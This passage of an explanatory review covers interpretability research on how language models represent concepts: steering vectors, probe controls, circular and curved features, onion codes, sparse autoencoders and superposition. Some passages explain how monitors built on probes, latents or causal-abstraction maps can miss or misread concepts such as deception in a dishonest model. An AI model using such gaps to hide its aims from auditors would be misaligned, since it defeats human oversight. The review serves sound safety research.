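because both sides equal the same log-odds. The two steps can differ only in ways that none of these activations detects. This holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but real text is less tidy: a sentence about a monarch and one about a nurse suggest different odds.

The second result drops the assumption of equal odds. When a text determines gender, the wrong word should have probability zero. Finite vectors can't produce a probability of exactly zero, so gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors, keeps lengthening the difference between the two word vectors. As the difference grows, it turns towards the direction that separates the two kinds of text by the widest margin. The separation problem is the same for every pair of words that differ only in gender, so all the differences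 turn towards the same direction.

The proof holds the activations fixed and covers a simplified part of training. In simulations, linear structure appeared even when Jiang and colleagues generated the dependencies between concepts at random, which suggests that the effect doesn't rely on well-structured data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, if models make identical predictions, a linear property holds in all of them or in none. Linearity would then follow from what a model has learned to predict, though two real training runs never give identical predictions. Like the theory of Park and colleagues, the proofs by Jiang and colleagues concern the last layer. They make directions for ordinary word-level concepts less surprising, but an auditor can't infer from them how a middle layer represents deception.

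### Steering hundreds of concepts

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) look for concept directions with the recursive feature machine, a nonlinear method that needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. At each layer, they train a predictor to recognise the concept from activations. They compute the predictor's gradient at each training example, which is the direction of change in the activation that raises the prediction fastest, and average the gradients' outer products into a matrix. Then they retrain the predictor so that distances along the influential directions count for more, and repeat the process. The matrix's leading eigenvector, the direction with the most influence on the prediction, becomes the concept vector. To steer the model, they add a multiple of each layer's vector to the activations at that layer.

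This method can return a vector even when the concept is not represented linearly. If the predictor were x₁², its gradient would always lie along the first axis and the method would return (1, 0), but the concept would be strong at both ends of that axis and weak in the middle. A comparison with linear probes is more informative. On HaluEval, which tests whether a detector can spot hallucinated answers, the nonlinear predictor scored 91.6 per cent at its best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B and logistic regression scored 92.8, so the linear readout did no worse. When Beaglehole and colleagues applied what the detectors had learned from question answering to hallucinations in general, the nonlinear predictor scored 82.0 per cent and logistic regression 71.0, so the linear readout generalised less well.

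In an expanded study, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (*Science*, 2026), the team extracted vectors for 512 concepts, in classes that MIT News describes as fears, moods, kinds of expert, favourite places and personas. Newer and larger models were more steerable, which is encouraging for safety plans because those are the models they must work on. But a reader can check whether steering worked for most of these concepts by recognising them in the model's output, which isn't possible for a hidden aim.

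Failures of steering are also hard to interpret, since the vector may have come from the wrong tokens or layers. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) revisited the same 512 concepts and steered about 95 per cent of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Hundreds had seemed unsteerable until the vectors were taken from different tokens and layers.

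The most direct challenge comes from Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, decomposing the vector into a sparse autoencoder's latents should reveal the latent for that concept. Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model. Across the 20 combinations of method and layer, the matching latent was among the top 20 for at most 0.4 per cent of concepts, or about four in 950. None of the rates differed significantly from chance. For comparison, 20 latents drawn at random from a dictionary of 16,000 would include the right one for about one concept in 950.

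The vectors Shukla trained by gradient descent had the largest effect on behaviour but were nearly perpendicular to the matching latents. Vectors from the analytical methods aligned with some latents, mostly ones for formatting and syntax.

This counts against the dictionary more than against linearity, because the steering vectors are themselves directions and adding them changed what the model wrote. The dictionary may lack the concept, spread it over many latents or carry the wrong labels. Even a perfect dictionary could fail the test, because a trained steering vector only has to produce the right output and may do so through activations that never occur naturally. Reading and steering directions can also differ, even in a linear model. If the capital-letter direction in the earlier example were (0.96, 0.28), the clean steering vector for gender would be (0.28, −0.96), about 74 degrees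 from the gender direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) offers another reason, which is that the differences researchers extract blend overlapping concepts in a way that varies from text to text.

Steering with the matching latent would help to separate these explanations. If the latent worked as well as the trained vector, the model would respond to two nearly perpendicular directions for one concept, which would be evidence against the claim that a concept corresponds to a single direction. If the latent had no effect, the problem would more likely be in the dictionary. Either way, an auditor cannot yet use a dictionary of latents to determine what a behaviour-changing vector represents.

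### When a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

Evidence for the readout sense comes mostly from probes. In d dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of d + 1 points unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, so a probe trained on 4,000 examples could fit random labels perfectly. Researchers therefore score probes on held-out texts, but words recur across texts, so a part-of-speech probe could memorise that "table" is usually a noun and score well on that word in new texts.

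Hewitt and Liang's control task exposes this kind of memorising by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can succeed on this task only by learning which word got which label. If a probe scored 95 per cent on the real task and 90 on the control, its accuracy on the real task would be weak evidence about the model. A control score of 60 would make it much stronger evidence.

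Control tasks do not guard against real correlations between concepts in the data. Park and colleagues give the example of a data set whose French texts are mostly about men. A probe for French trained on it could also learn to detect texts about men. Word pairs that differ only in language avoid this problem, but few of the concepts an auditor cares about can be isolated this way.

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, argue that activations are the wrong place to look for concepts, because whether activations are separable doesn't depend on what the network then computes from them. A ReLU, a common type of neuron, outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, so the boundary between on and off is flat. If it responds to one group of inputs and not to another, the groups lie on opposite sides of that boundary, and a linear probe could separate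 them. But a probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the distinction, because the next layer might give the probe's direction zero weight.

They propose probing centroids instead of activations. For a given part of a network, the centroid lists how much a small change in each input entry would change the sum of the outputs. To compare the two approaches, they trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing in ten colours, varied how strongly colour correlated with garment type, and probed for colour. They report that probes on centroids were less likely than probes on activations to find a colour feature that the network did not use.

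The experiment used small networks, and for transformers the underlying geometry is only approximate. Because the centroid is computed from the sum of the outputs, it could also miss a feature that affects which of two answers the model gives. For example, a change that raises the score for "honest" by 1 and lowers the score for "dishonest" by 1 leaves the sum unchanged.

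## Concepts that need more than one direction

A model can represent a concept in a form that no single direction captures, even when a linear probe for the concept scores well. A concept laid out as a circle takes two directions, and one laid out as a winding curve may take six. In one small network, researchers found a code that relies on the size of vectors and does not separate into directions. Some of these forms are harder to interpret than others.

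### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions at once. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are independent or that are never active together. If latitude and longitude vary independently, for example, they are two separate one-dimensional features.

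"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" (Engels et al., 2024) grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined their shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, an automatic score for irreducibility ranked the circle for days 9th, months 28th and years 15th.

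Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. A day k steps from Monday has a projection of cos(k × 51.4°) onto Monday's axis:

- Monday: 1.00
- Tuesday and Sunday: 0.62
- Wednesday and Saturday: −0.22
- Thursday and Friday: −0.90

Tuesday and Sunday have the same value on this axis. On the perpendicular axis, Tuesday is at 0.78 and Sunday is at −0.78. All seven days have different values there, but the values don't follow the order of the week. The value rises by 0.78 from Monday to Tuesday and falls by 0.54 from Wednesday to Thursday. With both axes, each day has its own point, and moving one day later is always the same rotation.

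A yes-or-no probe for Monday would work on this circle, because a threshold of 0.8 on Monday's axis separates Monday from the other six days. Someone could train seven such probes, one per day, without noticing that the days form a circle.

To test whether the models use the circle of days, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as inserting the entire activation from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about what guessing among seven days would give.

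The circle therefore encodes which day it is. It is less certain that the models do the arithmetic by rotating it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that Sheridan Feucht and others found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to compute.

Gupta and colleagues also question whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, as if the circle measured time continuously. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed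 the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering by the same amount along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by between one and two hours, so the model has something like a direction for time of day, nearly perpendicular to the circle.

When Gupta and colleagues steered an early layer steadily round the circle of weekdays, the model's behaviour changed in seven steps, shifting little near each day and rapidly in between. Behaviour changed more smoothly when they steered close to the output, which may explain why earlier work took the circle to be continuous. However, weekdays are a discrete concept, and they have not tested one that varies continuously, such as colour.

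Weekday positions were not fully stable in the researchers' tests on ordinary web text, because the words before a weekday shifted all seven positions together. This scattered the activations for a single day over about 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 apart. Subtracting the shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23. To measure that shift, the researchers had to run each text seven times, once with each day in the final position. A monitor could do that only for concepts whose alternatives can be listed.

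### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives text as tokens, without the number of characters in each. It has to count the characters in the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model placed the line breaks correctly with high probability.

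A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5 per cent of the variation. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and they needed six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of its variation. A probe can predict the count accurately from one direction while missing the curve's twists, so a high R² does not show that the model stores the count along that direction alone.

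Gurnee and colleagues showed in two experiments that the model uses the curve. When they removed the six-dimensional subspace, predictions got worse mainly where the next token was a line break. In the other experiment, they changed only those six dimensions, replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

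They give two reasons why a single direction would not be enough, one of which is resolution. To keep 150 counts apart on a line, the model would need either an enormous range of values or gaps too small to tell apart from noise. A flat circle would be little better, because neighbouring counts would be only 2.4 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. Extra dimensions let the curve bend so that counts a few characters apart point in clearly different directions.

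The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by rotating and stretching them and taking a dot product. If count i and width w were single numbers, the dot product would be a multiple of i × w, which keeps growing as either number grows, whether or not they match. If they were angles on a circle, the dot product would be the cosine of their difference, which is largest when they match. In Haiku, some attention heads rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The heads then respond most strongly when the line is nearly full.

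The last step is again linear, because the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this boundary ranked a random place that needed a line break above a random place that did not in 91 per cent of comparisons.

### What a dictionary does with a curve

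Two directions are enough to describe a flat circle, but nearly every point on it has a component along both, so two latents along those directions would almost always be active together. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for active latents. Engels and colleagues point out that the autoencoder is therefore likely to learn many latents that each cover a short stretch of the circle.

The number of latents needed to represent a circle depends on how many may be active at once. If only one of n evenly spaced latents may be active at a time, the worst error in reconstructing a point on a circle of radius 1 is sin(180°/n), so keeping the error below 0.05 takes 63 latents. If two may be active together, three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly. An auditor who treats each latent as a concept would therefore count 63 concepts in the first case and three in the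 second, even though the circle is the same.

In a dictionary of 10 million latents for Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that together cover the character count. For example, one is active between roughly 35 and 55 characters, and another between roughly 45 and 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. This description is accurate but needlessly complicated, and the researchers call the extra effort of working with it a complexity tax.

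Even so, the dictionary got the team started. They had first tried to understand the mechanism with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The latents helped them find the right ones, though the latents were also confusing at first. Dozens seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and the differences became clear only when the team tested them on text with controlled widths. An automatic labeller may never find those differences. In T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, automatic labels for such latents often missed their role in counting.

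A monitor that relies on a latent covering only one stretch of a curve will miss the rest of the curve. If a model represented the severity of a planned harm along a curve, a latent chosen because it was active on moderate cases could be inactive on extreme ones.

Grouping the latents recovers some of the lost structure. Engels and colleagues obtained a plane from a group of Mistral latents at layer 8, and it also worked for interventions at layer 6. A circle they fitted directly to layer 8 had almost no effect at layer 6. It is hard to know which latents belong together when nobody knows what shape to expect. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work by Usha Bhalla and others that argues for analysing whole curves and surfaces, known as manifolds, instead of individual directions. Gurnee and colleagues call for methods that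 find such shapes automatically. Their own approach took a lot of researchers' time and relied on knowing that the quantity was a count.

Another line of work changes how latents combine. An ordinary sparse autoencoder adds up its active latents, so "star" and "coffee" together can only produce the sum of their two directions. If the model represents Starbucks as something else, the dictionary needs a separate latent for it. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add terms for combinations. Leaving out the terms for triples, the rebuilt activation is

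x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ Σ zᵢzⱼcᵢⱼ

where zᵢ is the strength of latent i, aᵢ is its direction, cᵢⱼ is an extra direction for the pair i and j, b is a constant vector, and λ is a learned weight. The extra direction for "star" and "coffee" contributes only when both are active. Each latent's strength still comes from a linear readout of the activation, passed through a step that keeps only a few latents active.

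Probes trained on PolySAE's latents scored about 8 per cent higher on average than probes trained on ordinary latents, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The comparison covered four models, the largest of them Gemma-2-2B, and the reconstruction error was about the same. The strength of a learned interaction was almost unrelated to how often its latents occurred together (a correlation of 0.06), which suggests that the interaction terms capture more than word statistics.

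PolySAE handles combinations of latents but was not designed to trace curves. It makes a list of latents harder to use as evidence, because each latent's contribution depends on which others are active. A dictionary of 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs. PolySAE keeps this manageable by routing all the interactions through a small shared set of directions, often 64, but an auditor would have to understand those directions as well as the latents.

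### Tokens stored by size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a much less linear code in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units, networks that read one token at a time and store their memory in a single vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. This requires the network to remember which token was in each position. They expected it to give each position its own subspace.

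The smallest networks instead used the same directions for every position and marked the position by size. Suppose token A is (1, 0) and token B is (0, 1), and the network stores the first token at full strength and the second at one tenth. The four possible sequences become

AA = (1.1, 0), AB = (1, 0.1), BA = (0.1, 1), BB = (0, 1.1)

These points lie on a straight line in that order, so the second token alternates between A and B along the line. A linear classifier can split the line at only one point, so it cannot identify the second token correctly in all four cases. The network can identify it because it first outputs the larger token and subtracts it, then reads what is left. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

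They tested three descriptions of the code by using each to alter the stored sequence and checking whether the network then produced the altered version. The table gives the percentage of successful changes by network size (the number of entries in the memory vector).

| Description tested | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
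| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Position marked by size | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

In the networks with 64 entries, neither linear probes nor more flexible probes designed to read all positions at once could recover the sequence from the memory vector. Only probes that extracted one token at a time succeeded.

A shortage of dimensions is a plausible cause. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far too many for each to have its own perpendicular direction in 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30 directions. Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models face a similar shortage, because they represent a huge number of features in comparatively few dimensions. But they did not test any transformers, and the larger recurrent networks did have linear subspaces. The code also suits only data that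 the network reads back in a fixed order. It proves that training can produce a representation that no linear method can read, but it doesn't show how common such representations are in the models that auditors care about.

### What a linear subspace rescues

In 2024, Chris Olah replied to the early findings about circles. According to Csordás and colleagues, he thinks the important part of the linear representation hypothesis is that features correspond to directions, and that it matters less whether each feature has only one. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense, since each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

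Probes still mostly work when a concept needs more than one direction. A researcher can project the activation onto two directions, or six, and read a position from the numbers. Researchers can also still remove or change the concept if they include every dimension. Deleting only Monday's axis from the circle would leave Tuesday at 0.78 and Sunday at −0.78 on the other axis, so a model could still tell them apart. Researchers therefore have to know how many dimensions the concept occupies, and a high score from a one-dimensional probe does not establish that, as Haiku's character count shows.

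Allowing a concept to occupy a subspace instead of a single direction does not account for the onion code, because all the code's positions share one subspace and projecting onto it does not separate them. The whole activation space is also a linear subspace of itself, so saying that a concept occupies a subspace is informative only when the subspace is small and largely reserved for that concept.

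The reply helps less when a plan needs a complete inventory of concepts. A developer could in principle list subspaces instead of directions, but existing dictionaries list latents, and somebody has to decide which latents together form a circle or a curve and which are separate concepts. No one knows how many such shapes there are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and could not tell whether this was because few exist, because most have more than two dimensions, or because their method missed them. The clear cases so far are quantities with a natural order, such as dates and counts, rather than properties like deception. They give an auditor a reason to check the shape of deception's representation, but they are not evidence that it is curved.

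### When any algorithm fits any network

One response to the onion code would be to allow readouts of any shape. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this allows too much. They study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". A candidate algorithm for completing it might first find the name that occurs twice and then choose the other one.

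To test whether a network implements a particular algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable in the algorithm. The researcher runs the network on one sentence, replaces the coordinates for a variable such as "repeated name" with those from another sentence, converts the result back into an activation and lets the network continue. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In most studies, the map is linear.

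Sutter and colleagues show that an unrestricted map can perfectly match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The algorithm must be deterministic and free of loops, and it must give the same outputs as the network on the inputs in question. The conditions on the network include input-injectivity (different inputs produce different activations) and output-surjectivity (the activations at a layer can lead to every possible output).

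These conditions help because they let the map compute the algorithm, so the network only has to output the answer. If every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activation and fill in the values the algorithm's variables would have. When the researcher changes one of those values, the reverse map needs an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's new answer, and output-surjectivity guarantees that one exists.

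The experiments suggest that this danger is practical as well as theoretical. On the task with the two names, Sutter and colleagues fitted nonlinear maps to untrained language models with random weights and reached 100 per cent accuracy. Such maps could also match the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. On a simpler task of comparing objects, nonlinear maps scored above 80 per cent on untrained networks. Earlier work with linear maps had found the algorithm easier to locate in the first layer of a trained network than in later ones, but this difference disappeared when more powerful maps were used.

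Linear maps avoid the problem, but an auditor who uses only linear maps would miss an onion code. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. In a safety case, the choice of map could determine the verdict, because a flexible enough map could let a developer find an honest algorithm in a dishonest model, or let a critic find the reverse.

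Csordás and colleagues' results show how hard the choice can be. Their onion description is far from an unrestricted map, because it has a simple, fixed form that they proposed before fitting it. Yet it succeeded 94 per cent of the time on the largest networks, where the linear description succeeded every time. They suspect that the scaling can imitate what those networks do. If so, a successful intervention is compatible with more than one account of the code.

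Comparing a trained network with an untrained one offers a partial check, much as random labels do for probes. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps could reach perfect accuracy on the task with the two names. If an auditor needs an elaborate map to find an honest algorithm in a trained model, and can find it with an equally elaborate map in a copy with random weights, then finding it in the trained model is not evidence that the model learned to be honest.

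## Superposition and sparse dictionaries

A model that represents every concept as a direction may still have more concepts than dimensions. An activation with 4,096 entries has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles, and a model that can discuss law, cookery and chemistry in dozens of languages probably needs more. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent the extra concepts with overlapping directions. This works only if few features are active at a time, so the hypothesis depends on the sparsity claim. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping features, and the case for using them is much weaker if the features don't overlap.

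### Why a neuron might respond to unrelated things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues explain such neurons by two opposing pressures. The nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. But a layer with more features than neurons can't have a separate neuron for each feature, so superposition pushes features into combinations of neurons, in effect letting the network simulate a larger one.

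Suppose an activation has two entries and the network has to store three topics, with whales at (1, 0), tax at (−0.5, 0.87) and jazz at (−0.5, −0.87), 120 degrees apart. If a text is only about whales, the activation is (1, 0), and its projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A later layer that replaces negative numbers with zero gets the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If a text is about whales and tax, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the same layer gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both topics appear at half strength. The network can therefore store three topics in two dimensions with little error as long as they rarely occur together. Someone who looked only at the first entry would see it change for all three topics and call it polysemantic.

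If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But these polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, because they can also occur without it. For example, a two-neuron layer could store whales along (1, 1) and tax along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both topics.

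### The noise on a readout

When directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. To estimate how much, take random directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions. The squares of a direction's projections onto 4,096 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096, and a typical projection is 1/64, or about 0.016. If 100 features are active at strength 1, each adds an error of about this size to the readout of any other feature. The errors have random signs and partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of their number:

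√100 × 1/64 = 10/64 ≈ 0.16

This noise is small enough for a probe that reads one feature, but it is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to list every active feature. Suppose the model has a million features and the auditor counts a feature as active if its reading is above 0.5. An inactive feature passes that threshold about once in 1,500 readings, so the list would contain about 690 false entries and 100 true ones. A threshold of 0.75 would leave less than one false entry on average but miss five or six of the active features. If only ten features were active, the noise would be about 0.05 and a threshold of 0.5 would produce almost no errors.

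### Storing features and reading them

A model might arrange its features better than at random. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study how well any arrangement could do. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as equivalent. A model stores features linearly if its activation x is a weighted sum of feature directions:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

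Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. The features are linearly readable if each one also has a vector eᵢ such that eᵢ·x is within a small error ε of zᵢ. The two-token onion code stores its tokens linearly, but no linear readout can recover the weaker token.

Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once, and d the number of dimensions. If the decoder can be nonlinear, classical results show that d in proportion to k log(m/k) is enough. One such decoder searches for the set of strengths with the smallest total that reproduces the activation exactly. For linear readouts, Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error and ignoring constant factors,

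- k² log m dimensions are enough
- (k²/log k) × log(m/k) dimensions are necessary

With either a linear or a nonlinear decoder, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a model could hold many more features than dimensions and still read them linearly. But ten times as many active features require roughly ten times as many dimensions with a nonlinear decoder and up to a hundred times as many with a linear one.

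The square comes from requiring every readout to be correct for every possible set of k active features. In the calculation with random directions, the errors mostly cancelled. In the worst case they all have the same sign, and 100 errors of 1/64 add up to about 1.6, which is larger than the reading of a real feature. To rule that out, Garg and colleagues keep every overlap below ε/k. With an error limit of 0.5, the formula in their proof gives about 23,000 dimensions for a million features if at most ten are active. If 100 can be active, it gives 2.3 million dimensions, which is more than one per feature, so the construction is useless in that case. The formula's constants are loose, and a model reading ordinary text may never meet the worst case. But developers must allow for it if they want to prove a limit on behaviour or if their users choose inputs to cause trouble.

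A readout works if the reading direction eᵢ is nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of all the other features, a condition that many arrangements satisfy. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which each feature's storage and reading directions are almost perpendicular, while all the storage directions point nearly the same way. Such cases do not occur if all the vectors have lengths close to 1.

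### Inside a sparse autoencoder

Chris Olah wrote in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of papers and research notes, that he would once have named superposition as the field's most important open problem, but that researchers had since made significant progress on it. Much of that progress came from sparse autoencoders, which have an encoder and a decoder. For each latent i, the encoder computes

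zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is the direction the latent reads and cᵢ is a learned constant. ReLU is the activation rule: it replaces negative results with zero. If cᵢ is −0.5, interference of 0.16 leaves the latent inactive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active latents:

x̂ = b + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

Apart from the constant vector b, this is the formula for linear storage. Training adjusts all the directions and constants to make the following loss small on average over many activations:

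‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁‖a₁‖ + z₂‖a₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖aᵢ‖, because otherwise training could halve every zᵢ, double every aᵢ and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty.

The penalty also makes latent values too small. If x is exactly one dictionary direction of length 1 and b is zero, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, z is 0.9 instead of 1. Many researchers instead use a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Its drawback is that it allows the same number of latents for a greeting as for a dense legal clause.

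A top-k rule guarantees that no more than k latents are active, and a researcher can measure the reconstruction error on any set of texts. Training does not guarantee that the error is small or that another run would find the same latents. It also does not guarantee that a latent matches a feature, because the loss does not measure meaning or how the model uses the activation.

Suppose a model represents "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1) and uses them separately, but its inputs are mostly red squares, which produce the activation (1, 1). Two accurate latents would each have a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single "red square" latent along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same activation with a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. If red squares are common enough, training favours the combined latent, although the model has no such feature. A top-k rule creates a similar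 incentive, because the combined latent uses only one of the k allowed latents instead of two.

The classical theorem's guarantee that a nonlinear decoder can recover sparse features exactly doesn't transfer to sparse autoencoders. The theorem assumes that the decoder is given the storage directions and that they are suitably arranged, whereas an autoencoder has to learn its directions from data. The autoencoder's encoder is also much simpler than the theorem's decoder. Each latent is a linear readout with an added constant and an activation function, and Garg and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to readouts of this form.

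Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. In an example from *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, a latent for "scientist" splits into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary. Researchers can't use the loss to determine which size is right, and Anthropic researchers caution in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the loss is an imperfect guide to whether latents are useful.

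### The case that neurons are already clean

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misinterpreted the polysemantic neurons that led them to the idea of superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, the paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape shared by pointed faces and the fronts of cars. It also responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

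Cammarata thinks that networks group similar things together, and that what looks like arbitrary packing is mostly "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect offshoots of what it first detected. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, the things that share a neuron are a clue to its function. Under superposition, an auditor would learn almost nothing from them, because the network could have packed its features in many other ways that worked nearly as well.

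*Zoom In* had also presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, apparently so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata says no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. He added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range in size. He reports that the small versions were broadly legible and that their neurons covered coarser concepts. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a larger one had neurons for many specific kinds. If networks packed unrelated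 concepts together when they ran short of neurons, the small versions should have been the least legible.

This is good evidence against superposition in the neurons of these image models, but weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 sorts images into about 1,000 categories and has about as many neurons in its last layer, while a language model has no such short list of things to recognise.

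For language, Cammarata gives preliminary estimates from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. He counts neuron poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

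The share counted as clean is higher when each neuron's positive and negative poles are counted separately than when whole neurons are counted. A neuron whose positive values track one topic and whose negative values track another has two clean poles, even though the neuron as a whole tracks two topics. If each pole had an independent 90 per cent chance of being clean, both would be clean in 81 per cent of neurons.

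Cammarata contrasts his estimates with the results of an OpenAI project he started, which in 2023 found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the two figures aren't comparable. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, a figure with a sampling error of only about four percentage points. The model hasn't changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools or a looser standard, but the figures don't show how much comes from each.

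### How much depends on the definition

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and cautions that its numbers depend on how many weak activations he includes and on what he counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations, but these samples were small. He regards any single score as a rough guide.

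He also describes cases in which a neuron appeared to mix unrelated concepts because the tool was poor. Some of the Titanic neuron's "unrelated" activations occurred where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only earlier text. Another neuron responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

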